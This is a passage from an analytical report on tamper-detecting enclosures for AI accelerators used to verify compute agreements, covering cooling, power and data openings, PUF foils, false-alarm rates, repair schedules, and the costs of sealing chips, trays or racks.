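The loop also needs a pump, a moving part inside a box that nobody is supposed to open. If the pump failed at full load, the chip would overheat quickly, and a tamper sensor triggered by extreme heat might erase the keys. To prevent this, the accelerator would have to shut itself down before it reached the sensor's threshold.

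### Air through foam

Air carries far less heat than the same volume of water. Removing 1,200 watts takes about 65 litres of air a second if the air warms by 15 K. At 3 metres per second, that flow needs an opening of over 200 square centimetres.

Petrie and Aarne propose filling the opening with metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure. A rigid probe would have to crush or pierce the foam, and radio measurements would check the foam's exact shape. A thin flexible probe might still pass through the pores. The foam would also resist the airflow and collect dust, which could slowly change the radio reading. The anti-tamper radio tests found that fans disturb such measurements too. Petrie and Aarne report no test of foam monitored this way.

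Foam would not suit Nvidia's newest machines. 2CRSi says Rubin has no air-cooled version, and *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) describes liquid cooling as mandatory for the previous generation's 72-GPU racks, which draw about 120 to 140 kilowatts. It also lists a system with eight of Intel's Gaudi 3 accelerators at about 8 to 10 kilowatts, with air or liquid cooling, and an air-cooled SambaNova rack at about 10 to 15 kilowatts. Foam is therefore an option for these systems, and for older GPUs such as the H100 that an agreement might also cover.

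Liquid cooling may help the anti-tamper radio, because a fully liquid-cooled tray has no fans, which are one of the main sources of disturbance to the signal. Moving coolant could also disturb the signal, and someone would have to measure how much.

### Power feeds

A closed barrier that fits tightly around the chip also has to let in a great deal of current. GPU chips run at around one volt, so a 2,300-watt chip draws roughly 2,300 amps. At an illustrative 5 amps per square millimetre of copper, the conductors passing through the barrier need a total cross-section of 460 square millimetres, about the size of a large postage stamp.

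The current is much smaller upstream of the voltage regulators. Power reaches Rubin trays at about 48 volts, according to 2CRSi, so one GPU needs about 48 amps. A copper wire 3.5 millimetres thick could carry that. Putting the regulators inside the enclosure would therefore shrink the power opening to roughly the size of a coolant pipe. Nvidia plans to move to 800 volts, at which the same GPU would need less than 3 amps. A wire one millimetre thick would then be enough, but the higher voltage would require better insulation and more conversion equipment inside the enclosure.

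A solid conductor fills the hole it passes through, but an attacker might drill along a thick one without touching the mesh on either side. Bending the conductor, or splitting it into thin strips that enter at different points, would make this harder.

The power feed also allows attacks that don't require making a hole, such as the voltage disturbances that IBM's cards monitor for. An owner could measure small changes in the current to learn what the chip is doing. The enclosure would therefore need voltage sensors, and filters to smooth the current that can be measured from outside. Smoothing 2,300 watts takes much larger components than smoothing 20 watts. 2CRSi says Rubin racks already have equipment that cuts peak current by up to 25 per cent, but it is meant to protect the electricity supply from sudden swings, not to hide information.

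### High-speed links

An HSM exchanges short messages with its server over a few wires, while an accelerator constantly exchanges data with its neighbours. Nvidia gives a bandwidth of 14.4 terabytes per second for the GPU-to-GPU links from one Rubin tray, which holds four GPUs. If each pair of wires carries 200 gigabits per second in one direction, these links need 576 pairs.

Connections to the wider network are slower, at 1.6 terabits per second per GPU, or 0.8 terabytes per second for the tray. An enclosure around the whole rack would keep the faster links inside and let only this network traffic through, cutting the data that crosses the barrier by a factor of 18. How many accelerators to seal together also depends on how often they need repairs.

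Optical fibre would make the openings smaller. A standard fibre is about 0.25 millimetres across with its protective coating, so its hole would be slightly smaller than the 0.3-millimetre holes that the Fraunhofer cover was designed to detect. Glass also does not conduct electricity, so the fibre would carry out of the enclosure only the signals that the transmitter puts into the light. But the parts that convert electrical signals to light would have to sit inside the barrier, where they would add heat and could fail.

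Whatever the links are made of, the owner can reach them outside the enclosure and read or alter the data. The accelerators therefore have to encrypt it, and Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for Nvidia's older H100. They assume about 75 operations for each byte, to encrypt the data and to detect changes to it. Divided by the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second that the chip can perform, this gives:

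| Traffic to encrypt | Data rate per accelerator | Share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Between the accelerator and its host computer | 128 gigabytes per second | About 0.5% |
| Between GPUs | 900 gigabytes per second | About 3% |
| Between the GPU and its memory | About 3,000 gigabytes per second | About 11% |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated circuits could encrypt the data more efficiently. The estimates give a good reason to put the memory inside the barrier. They also show that encrypting the links between GPUs is practical, so the designer does not need to stop the owner from touching those cables.

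Even with encryption, the mesh has an opening around the cable. A connector the owner can unplug has to sit outside the mesh, and its wires have to pass through in a pattern that leaves no room for a probe.

### Fingerprints beside a hot chip

A foil that supplies the key has to give almost the same readings every time, but the inside of a Rubin machine is hotter than the published designs allow for. Garb and colleagues designed their error correction for 5 to 35 °C. The coolant enters the rack at 45 °C, so a foil touching even the coolest pipe would be above that range.

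Foil kept away from the pipes may still get too hot, because cold plates don't capture all the heat. 2CRSi says that they can capture roughly 98 per cent of a rack's heat. The remaining 2 per cent of 2,300 watts is 46 watts, more than twice the heat assumed for a whole HSM card. A closed box with a surface of 1,000 square centimetres loses about one watt to still air for each degree above room temperature. In a 25 °C room, its walls would settle at around 70 °C unless something else cooled them. The Fraunhofer temperature tests stopped at 60 °C.

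Uneven heat is harder to correct for than even heat, because the Fraunhofer circuit's correction relies on the cells in a group drifting together. If one side of a foil lies near the 45 °C inlet and the other near a 65 °C outlet, the cells on each side can drift by different amounts, and the correction then removes only part of the error.

The device could avoid this problem by deriving its key only at a known temperature. It needs the key at startup, before the accelerator has done any work. If inspectors enrolled the device with the chip idle and the coolant circulating at 45 °C, the device could wait for the same conditions at every later start. Monitoring after startup would still have to tolerate the heat of a full workload, but it can look for sudden changes instead of reproducing an exact key. Nobody appears to have tested this on an accelerator.

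Repeated heating also strains the materials. An aluminium wall 50 centimetres long grows by about 0.2 millimetres when it warms by 20 K, which is twice the width of the tracks in the Fraunhofer cover. A foil glued to the wall has to stretch with it. This could happen many times a day, because the GPUs in a rack often start and stop heavy work together. If the stretching eventually cracked a track, the damage would look like an intrusion.

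Vibration could affect the readings because they depend on tiny distances. A small change in the gap between two electrodes changes their capacitance by about the same proportion. The Fraunhofer foil tolerates a shift of about one part in 15,000 in a single capacitance. If 50 micrometres of plastic separated the electrodes, a change in thickness of about 3 nanometres would reach that limit. Most of the movement from a pump or fan should squeeze neighbouring cells equally and cancel out, and averaging ten readings removes some of the rest. The effects of a slowly shifting clamp or a loose corner, like the flaps in the Fraunhofer ageing tests, would not cancel out.

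Nobody seems to have published measurements of how these foils behave on a vibrating, liquid-cooled machine. A rigid mount and a full layer of resin would probably help, but resin around hot parts brings back the conduction problem.

### What developers have built

The company TamperSec says it develops physical enclosures for AI hardware and that its product prevents nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips. It presents the enclosures as a way to protect model weights and to stop people disabling governance mechanisms on the chip. When it advertised for an engineer, the job included designing and prototyping tamper-detection parts such as sensor layers, so at least some of the design was still in progress.

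Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that monitors an accelerator by measuring its power use at high resolution, rather than acting as a barrier. The 2025 BSides Las Vegas talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* reports tests of a destructive tamper response on Nvidia P100 GPUs. Some arrangements destroyed the chip and others left it intact. The tests did not include a barrier to detect an intruder, and the speaker names a self-contained enclosure around the chip as future work.

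The closest certified product is probably Private Machines' server enclosure, but its certificate does not cover whether the design could remove the heat a Rubin tray produces.

There appears to be no published independent test of a tamper-detecting enclosure around an AI accelerator running at full power. No outside party can currently name an enclosure that has kept a 1,200-watt accelerator cool for months, given few false alarms, and then detected a skilled attacker. TamperSec's claims could still be true, and a government laboratory may have tested one in secret.

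Chip makers have had little commercial reason to fill this gap. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) note that the threat models for commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks. Their preliminary draft, from March 2026, describes how an AI company might withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, a target known as Security Level 5. They call for tamper protection around the compute cores and memory, where data is unencrypted during computation, and for encryption on the links between accelerators.

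The draft also calls for shielded racks around systems that process the most sensitive models. Shielding stops radio emissions from leaking secrets, which is a different purpose from recording an intrusion. But a shielded rack needs openings for power, coolant and data that don't let radio signals out, and some of the work of designing them could also be useful for a tamper-detecting rack.

Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop and that customers have to involve the chip makers before the architecture is fixed. Meanwhile, rack power keeps rising. Walton, in *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure*, describes racks of around 600 kilowatts planned for 2027, more than two and a half times the 227 kilowatts that Supermicro's Rubin cooling is sized for. A team that starts designing an enclosure for Rubin could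 easily finish after operators have begun to replace Rubin.

### Guarding the building instead

Petrie and Aarne point out that the largest possible enclosure is the data centre itself. Its walls, guards and cameras don't have to conduct heat away from a chip, and nobody has to redesign the accelerator to fit inside it.

*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), from the US research institute RAND, proposes purpose-built facilities at Security Level 5 to protect trained models from the most advanced state attackers. The facilities would divide the system into strictly separated parts and use data diodes, devices that let information flow in only one direction. They would operate with restricted physical access, fixed software and limited connectivity. RAND says operators could build such facilities today with proven technologies, and recommends starting detailed design and prototyping.

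RAND accepts that these constraints make the facilities unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides from 2026, Comer, who works at RAND, and Young, a security consultant, take a similar approach to protecting an AI data centre from a state. They chose restricted physical inputs, as few people on site as possible, no networking, and a system whose users can tolerate intermittent availability. A company training frontier models would find these restrictions hard to accept.

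For an arms-control inspector, the bigger difficulty is that the operator controls access to the accelerators. RAND's facilities protect the operator's models from outsiders, and a guard employed by the operator provides no evidence that the operator hasn't tampered with the accelerators. The inspecting side would need its own guards, or cameras and locks that the operator can't override.

The system proposed in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* requires this kind of physical security. Access controls, guards and inspections would ensure that people install and wire the monitoring devices correctly, without anyone having to examine the silicon in depth. In principle, the system could use off-the-shelf components and work with existing AI hardware. It avoids the 750 K problem, but the owner has to let its rivals watch the building all the time, including during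 months when a sealed accelerator would need no visits.

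## Cost, false alarms and repairs

The barrier around a sealed accelerator costs the owner money, and it may slow the chip down or take up space in the rack. A false alarm can interrupt work or destroy hardware, and a technician can't replace a broken part inside an enclosure that nobody may open.

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that data centres would accept a cost increase of 1–2 per cent in typical scenarios, 5 per cent if regulation requires it, and 20 per cent if there is high-level support. The table converts these percentages into dollars using an assumed price of $4 million for a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs. The price comes from *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a study by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk.

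| Situation | Tolerable increase | Per rack | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1–2% | $40,000–80,000 | About $560–1,100 |
| Required by regulation | 5% | $200,000 | About $2,800 |
| High-level support | 20% | $800,000 | About $11,000 |

Each GPU costs about $56,000, including its share of the rack's other equipment. The guess applies to the cost of the whole data centre, so the real allowance is somewhat larger than the one in the table.

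### The price of the barrier

Hardware security module (HSM) prices are a poor guide to the cost of a tamper-responsive envelope, because most of the price probably pays for other things. The reseller CDW's product page, *Thales SafeNet Luna Network Hardware Security Modules A790*, lists a rack-mounted HSM at $38,786. Adding one to every GPU would raise the cost per GPU by about 70 per cent.

HSM makers don't seem to publish a breakdown, but their product ranges suggest what buyers pay for. Thales Trusted Cyber Technologies (2026) offers a standard and an enterprise model of the same plug-in card, which perform 1,400 and 14,000 RSA-2048 operations a second. IBM's *4770 Data Sheet* describes an IBM-designed processor with separate modes for banking, internet business and fast unencrypted-key work. Buyers also pay for certification and support, whose costs are spread over few units because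 sales are low. An accelerator would need only a small part of what HSM buyers pay for.

Security meshes don't seem to have a public price either. At an assumed $500, a pair of Fraunhofer covers and their measuring circuit would add about 0.9 per cent to the price of a GPU.

MIRI estimates that the parts for an enclosure around eight racks of AI hardware would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the racks' price. That is $60 to $260 per GPU. The enclosure is a sheet-metal room with doors, radio jammers, sensors and filters on the power cables. The filters probably cost the most, while the raw steel costs a few hundred dollars.

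This estimate is a work in progress from a three-week project and assumes mass production. The design is also meant to stop hidden communication, so its walls don't erase a key when someone drills through them, and a sensing mesh would cost extra.

MIRI expects guards and inspections to cost more than the enclosure. Taking apart ten racks could destroy $40 million of hardware, or 0.7 per cent of the price of a 100,000-GPU fleet. If the owner had altered one rack in ten, a sample of ten would include an altered rack about 65 per cent of the time. A good tamper record could save money by letting inspectors dismantle fewer racks, though they would still need to look for devices hidden before the enclosure was closed.

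Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside team could develop a working flexHEG for $10 million to $100 million, which is $100 to $1,000 per GPU if spread over 100,000 GPUs, or $10 to $100 if spread over a million. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) mention a prototype costing under $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor. It was not meant to meet all their security requirements, so it gives little idea of what a version that could resist attacks by states would cost.

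### Lost performance and space

A small loss of performance can cost more than the barrier. Petrie and Aarne earlier estimated that encrypting the links between GPUs would take about 3 per cent of an H100's computing power. For a $4 million rack, that loss is worth $120,000, while MIRI's enclosure costs at most about $19,000 per rack. Dedicated encryption circuits would reduce the loss, and a barrier around the whole rack would remove the need to encrypt the links inside it.

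The sensors themselves use very little power. The Fraunhofer measuring system draws 0.6 watts, which is negligible beside a 2,300-watt GPU.

Space matters more. Petrie and Aarne explain that packing accelerators closely allows shorter cables, which cost less and carry data with less delay. If thicker trays reduced a rack from 72 GPUs to 64, the operator would need nine racks to hold as many GPUs as eight did before, and some links that were inside one rack would have to run between racks.

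### How often an intact barrier fails

A device with a PUF barrier produces a false alarm if it can't rebuild its key although nobody has touched the barrier. Maringer and Hiller give two targets for designers: a failure rate below one in a million, or below one in a billion. If 100,000 devices each rebuild their key once a day, they make 36.5 million attempts a year:

36.5 million × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 37 failures a year

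36.5 million × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 0.037 failures a year, or one in 27 years

If random noise caused the failure, the device could measure again. Two independent failures in a row would be extremely rare, even at the looser target. The Philips coating design would have to change to allow this, because it shuts the chip down after one failed check. A second measurement would not help if the barrier had aged or become too hot.

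The detector in a running machine has far more opportunities to raise a false alarm. The Fraunhofer circuit takes 38 milliseconds to make one pass over all its cells. If 100,000 such circuits measured continuously, they would make about 80 trillion passes a year. To keep false alarms to 37 a year, no more than about one pass in two trillion could trigger one.

The detector could wait for three bad passes in a row before raising an alarm. If noise spoiled one pass in 100,000, three in a row would occur across the fleet about once in 12 years. An intruder would gain less than a tenth of a second. But a loose clamp or a hot spot can spoil many consecutive passes, so the calculation applies only to random noise.

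### What a false alarm costs

Suppose a false alarm only requires an inspector to check the barrier and enrol a new key. At an assumed $10,000 per visit, 37 alarms a year would cost $370,000, for a fleet worth about $5.6 billion. The interruptions would hardly be noticeable among ordinary failures. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a 100,000-GPU cluster has a failure roughly every 30 minutes, or about 17,500 a year.

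The inspector still has to find out whether an alarm was false. If the owner opened ten accelerators in a year with 37 false alarms, only about one alarm in five would be real. An alarm alone would therefore not prove cheating, but the inspector would miss every intrusion by dismissing them all. The barrier has to stay in good enough condition after an alarm for the inspector to check it for holes and repairs.

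Losing a key to a false alarm is less serious for an AI accelerator than for some other devices, because the accelerator can get a new attestation key, as long as the inspectors control the re-enrolment. By contrast, *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security*, a hardware designer's blog post, warns that a false trigger could wipe out millions of dollars in cryptocurrency if it erased the only keys.

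If each alarm destroyed a GPU, 37 alarms a year would cost about $2 million, or 0.04 per cent of the fleet's price. Self-destruction looks affordable at that rate, but the rate is a design target for rebuilding a key and doesn't include flat batteries, faulty sensors or technicians' mistakes. If those destroyed 1 per cent of the GPUs each year, they would cost $56 million a year and use up most of the 5 per cent tolerance in four years.

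The average also doesn't show the risk of many alarms at once. A cooling failure that set off the sensors in 1,000 GPUs and destroyed them all would cost $56 million. An agreement that requires only tamper evidence can avoid this risk, because an alarm need not destroy the chip.

### When something inside breaks

If each chip has a probability f of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure in a sealed unit of n chips is

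1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If chips fail independently at an illustrative rate of 5 per cent each, the chance that at least one fails is 34 per cent for eight chips and 98 per cent for 72.

*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) counts 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 GPUs. GPUs and the links between them caused 30 per cent of these, and GPU memory caused 17 per cent. Together they caused about 197 interruptions, a rate of about 8 a year for every 100 GPUs.

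Other sources suggest failure rates of a similar order of magnitude. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) mentions a 3,000-GPU cluster that averaged 56.6 hours between failures at its best, or about 5 per cent per GPU a year. A failure every half hour, as in the 100,000-GPU estimate, would mean 17.5 per cent a year from all causes.

| Yearly failure rate per GPU | One GPU | Tray of 4 | Server of 8 | Rack of 72 |
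|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (illustrative) | 1% | 4% | 8% | 52% |
| 5% (3,000-GPU cluster) | 5% | 19% | 34% | 98% |
| 8% (Llama 3 run) | 8% | 28% | 49% | Over 99% |
| 17.5% (100,000-GPU estimate) | 17.5% | 54% | 79% | Over 99% |

The 17.5 per cent may be too high. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between accelerators, cites a similar estimate of under half an hour, which assumes that each link from a network card to a switch lasts five years on average. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports production figures from Alibaba in which 0.057 per cent of such links fail each month, which implies an average life of about 146 years.

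Even the 8 per cent figure counts interruptions, which a restart may fix without anyone replacing a chip. But *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2–5 per cent a month in its AI clusters, and that many of these failures required repair by the vendor. If those percentages refer to servers with eight GPUs, they amount to about 3 to 7.5 per cent per GPU a year. The rate of failures that require opening an enclosure is therefore probably between the table's first and third rows.

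Sealing adds little to the cost of a failed GPU, which the operator would have to replace anyway. The extra cost comes from working hardware that the operator can't reach or has to discard along with the broken part. Throwing away a sealed tray because one of its four GPUs failed would waste three good ones, worth about $167,000.

Failures of cheap parts are a similar problem. *MCCL* lists links, network cards and optical transceivers among the components that fail in large clusters. A designer could leave plug-in transceivers outside the barrier, provided the data is encrypted before it reaches them. Some parts slow down instead of failing, and *MCCL* warns that these can hold back training for thousands of steps. If a slow part is inside a sealed unit, the operator might have to switch it off, even if a technician could have fixed it in an unsealed one.

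Testing before sealing should catch some faults. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster whose daily hardware failure rate fell from 2 to 0.1 per cent after its team dealt with recurring early problems. However, the owner can access the accelerators during testing, so inspectors would have to watch the tests or examine the hardware before sealing it.

### Spare chips inside the seal

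Petrie and Aarne suggest putting extra accelerators inside the enclosure so that the unit can keep working after a few fail. This is easier in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, where the GPUs communicate through central switches, than in Google's TPU systems, where each chip connects to its neighbours in a grid. In a grid, a failed chip blocks routes that other chips use.

Suppose a rack of 72 GPUs must stay closed for four years, and the owner wants at least a 95 per cent chance of never running out of spares. If 1 per cent of the GPUs fail permanently each year, 6 must be spares, or a twelfth of the rack. If 8 per cent fail each year, the number of spares rises to about 27, more than a third of the rack.

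The owner could also use all 72 GPUs, including the spares, and accept a gradual decline. The average loss over four years would be about 2 per cent at the lower failure rate, which is bearable, and 15 per cent at the higher one, which would need high-level support. *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator of AI clusters, can estimate how many spares a cluster needs for a given failure rate and recovery time, which would allow a more careful calculation.

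Neither calculation includes the rack's pumps, switches and power supplies. A failure in one of these could stop all 72 GPUs, so they would need their own spares or have to sit outside the barrier.

### Opening the seal under supervision

Letting technicians open the rack while inspectors watch is much cheaper. Suppose the technicians open each rack every three months, replace the failed GPUs, and enrol the barrier again. If 8 per cent of GPUs fail each year, a failed GPU waits six or seven weeks on average to be replaced, and the fleet loses only about 1 per cent of its capacity.

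A fleet of 100,000 GPUs fills about 1,390 racks, so this schedule means around 15 openings a day. If two inspectors spend four hours on each, the fleet needs about 25 full-time inspectors. Their annual cost would be less than 0.1 per cent of the fleet's price, assuming $150,000 each. But each of the 5,560 yearly openings gives the owner's staff access to 72 GPUs. Petrie and Aarne want maintenance rules that stop anyone from using a repair as cover for tampering.

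With sealed trays, the operator could instead swap a faulty tray for a spare and send the faulty one to a workshop where inspectors supervise the repair. At 8 per cent a year, the operator would send in about 19 trays a day. If each came back after two weeks, spares equal to just over 1 per cent of the fleet would be enough to replace the trays away for repair.

Two weeks would be slow by current standards. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a training system with roughly 2,000 accelerators, reports that the average time to return a faulty machine to use fell from 55 hours to 5 during 2025. These figures assume replacement hardware is immediately available, because the supplier's servicing schedule was the main bottleneck. An inspector's schedule could become another bottleneck, but with enough spare trays the delay would waste little computing time.

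### One chip, a tray or a rack

Small sealed units are better for both repairs and security. An attacker who gets through one rack enclosure reaches 72 GPUs. If defeating an enclosure costs $20,000, reaching 10,000 GPUs costs $200 million when each GPU has its own enclosure, but only about $2.8 million when each rack has one. A larger enclosure also has more surface on which an attacker could find a flaw.

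A barrier around a single chip can be added early in the supply chain, before the chip reaches its owner. Petrie and Aarne think getting past it to tamper with the logic would probably take advanced tools such as a focused ion beam. But the barrier has to fit each chip model closely, the memory and guarantee processor need protection too, and each protected unit has its own openings for power and data.

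Rack enclosures, by contrast, are quicker to design because they can follow standard dimensions, and they keep the fast links between GPUs inside.

A tray looks like a reasonable compromise for liquid-cooled machines. Operators can swap it without opening anything, and a successful attack exposes only four GPUs. However, the links between trays need encryption. If permanent failures are near 1 per cent a year, a sealed rack becomes more attractive because it could run for long periods without repairs.

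Repairs would be simplest if the sealed unit were the whole data centre, because technicians could then repair any machine without breaking a seal. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes covering a facility with attestation, tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can verify.

### Batteries and enrolment

A PUF barrier avoids the expense of batteries, but a powered mesh needs them for the device's whole life. If each battery lasted five years, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs with one battery per GPU would need 20,000 replacements a year. At ten minutes each, the work would occupy about two full-time employees. A mistake in one of every 1,000 replacements would erase the keys in 20 GPUs a year, or destroy those GPUs if they were designed to disable themselves. One battery per rack would cut replacements to fewer than 300 a year, but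 each mistake would affect 72 GPUs.

Some accelerators may not need a second battery. Petrie and Aarne use data from Epoch AI to estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation launches. A five-year battery would be enough for an accelerator installed shortly before that launch, but perhaps not for one installed two years earlier. The agreement might also cover accelerators too old for frontier work.

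Most of the cost of enrolment is labour. The foil measurement takes less than a second, but inspectors also have to check the hardware, watch the sealing and record the public key. HPE already sells a simpler service for shipping racks, in which its staff apply serial-numbered tamper-evident tape, record the numbers and photograph the sealed items.

If two inspectors spent ten minutes on each of 100,000 accelerators, the inspections would take about 33,000 working hours, or around 18 person-years. At $100 an hour, that would cost $3.3 million, or 0.06 per cent of the fleet's price. Finding enough inspectors whom both sides trust could be harder than paying them.

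### Adding a barrier later or building it in

Petrie and Aarne estimate that built-in hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older accelerators in frontier development. This is the sum of the one to four years needed to get the changes into all leading designs and the 2.7 to 3.9 years that the old generation remains useful after the new one launches. If manufacturers began in late 2026, the change would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. It would take longer if companies bought new computing power more slowly, because older accelerators would then make up a significant share of the total for longer.

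Retrofitting a basic tamper-evident enclosure could be faster. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 2 to 10 person-years of work and could be deployed within one to three years. They would start by testing existing seals, locks and cameras under realistic conditions. Such an enclosure is much less ambitious than a foil that derives a key or a mesh that disables the chip.

Taking accelerators out of service to fit the barriers would not cost much. A $56,000 GPU with a four-year working life costs about $38 a day, so a day's downtime is less than 0.1 per cent of its price. The difficulty is that a retrofitted barrier records only what happens after installation, and an owner who expects an agreement could alter the accelerators first. Inspectors would have to examine a sample of them before closing the enclosures, or the barriers would protect the owner's modifications from later inspection.
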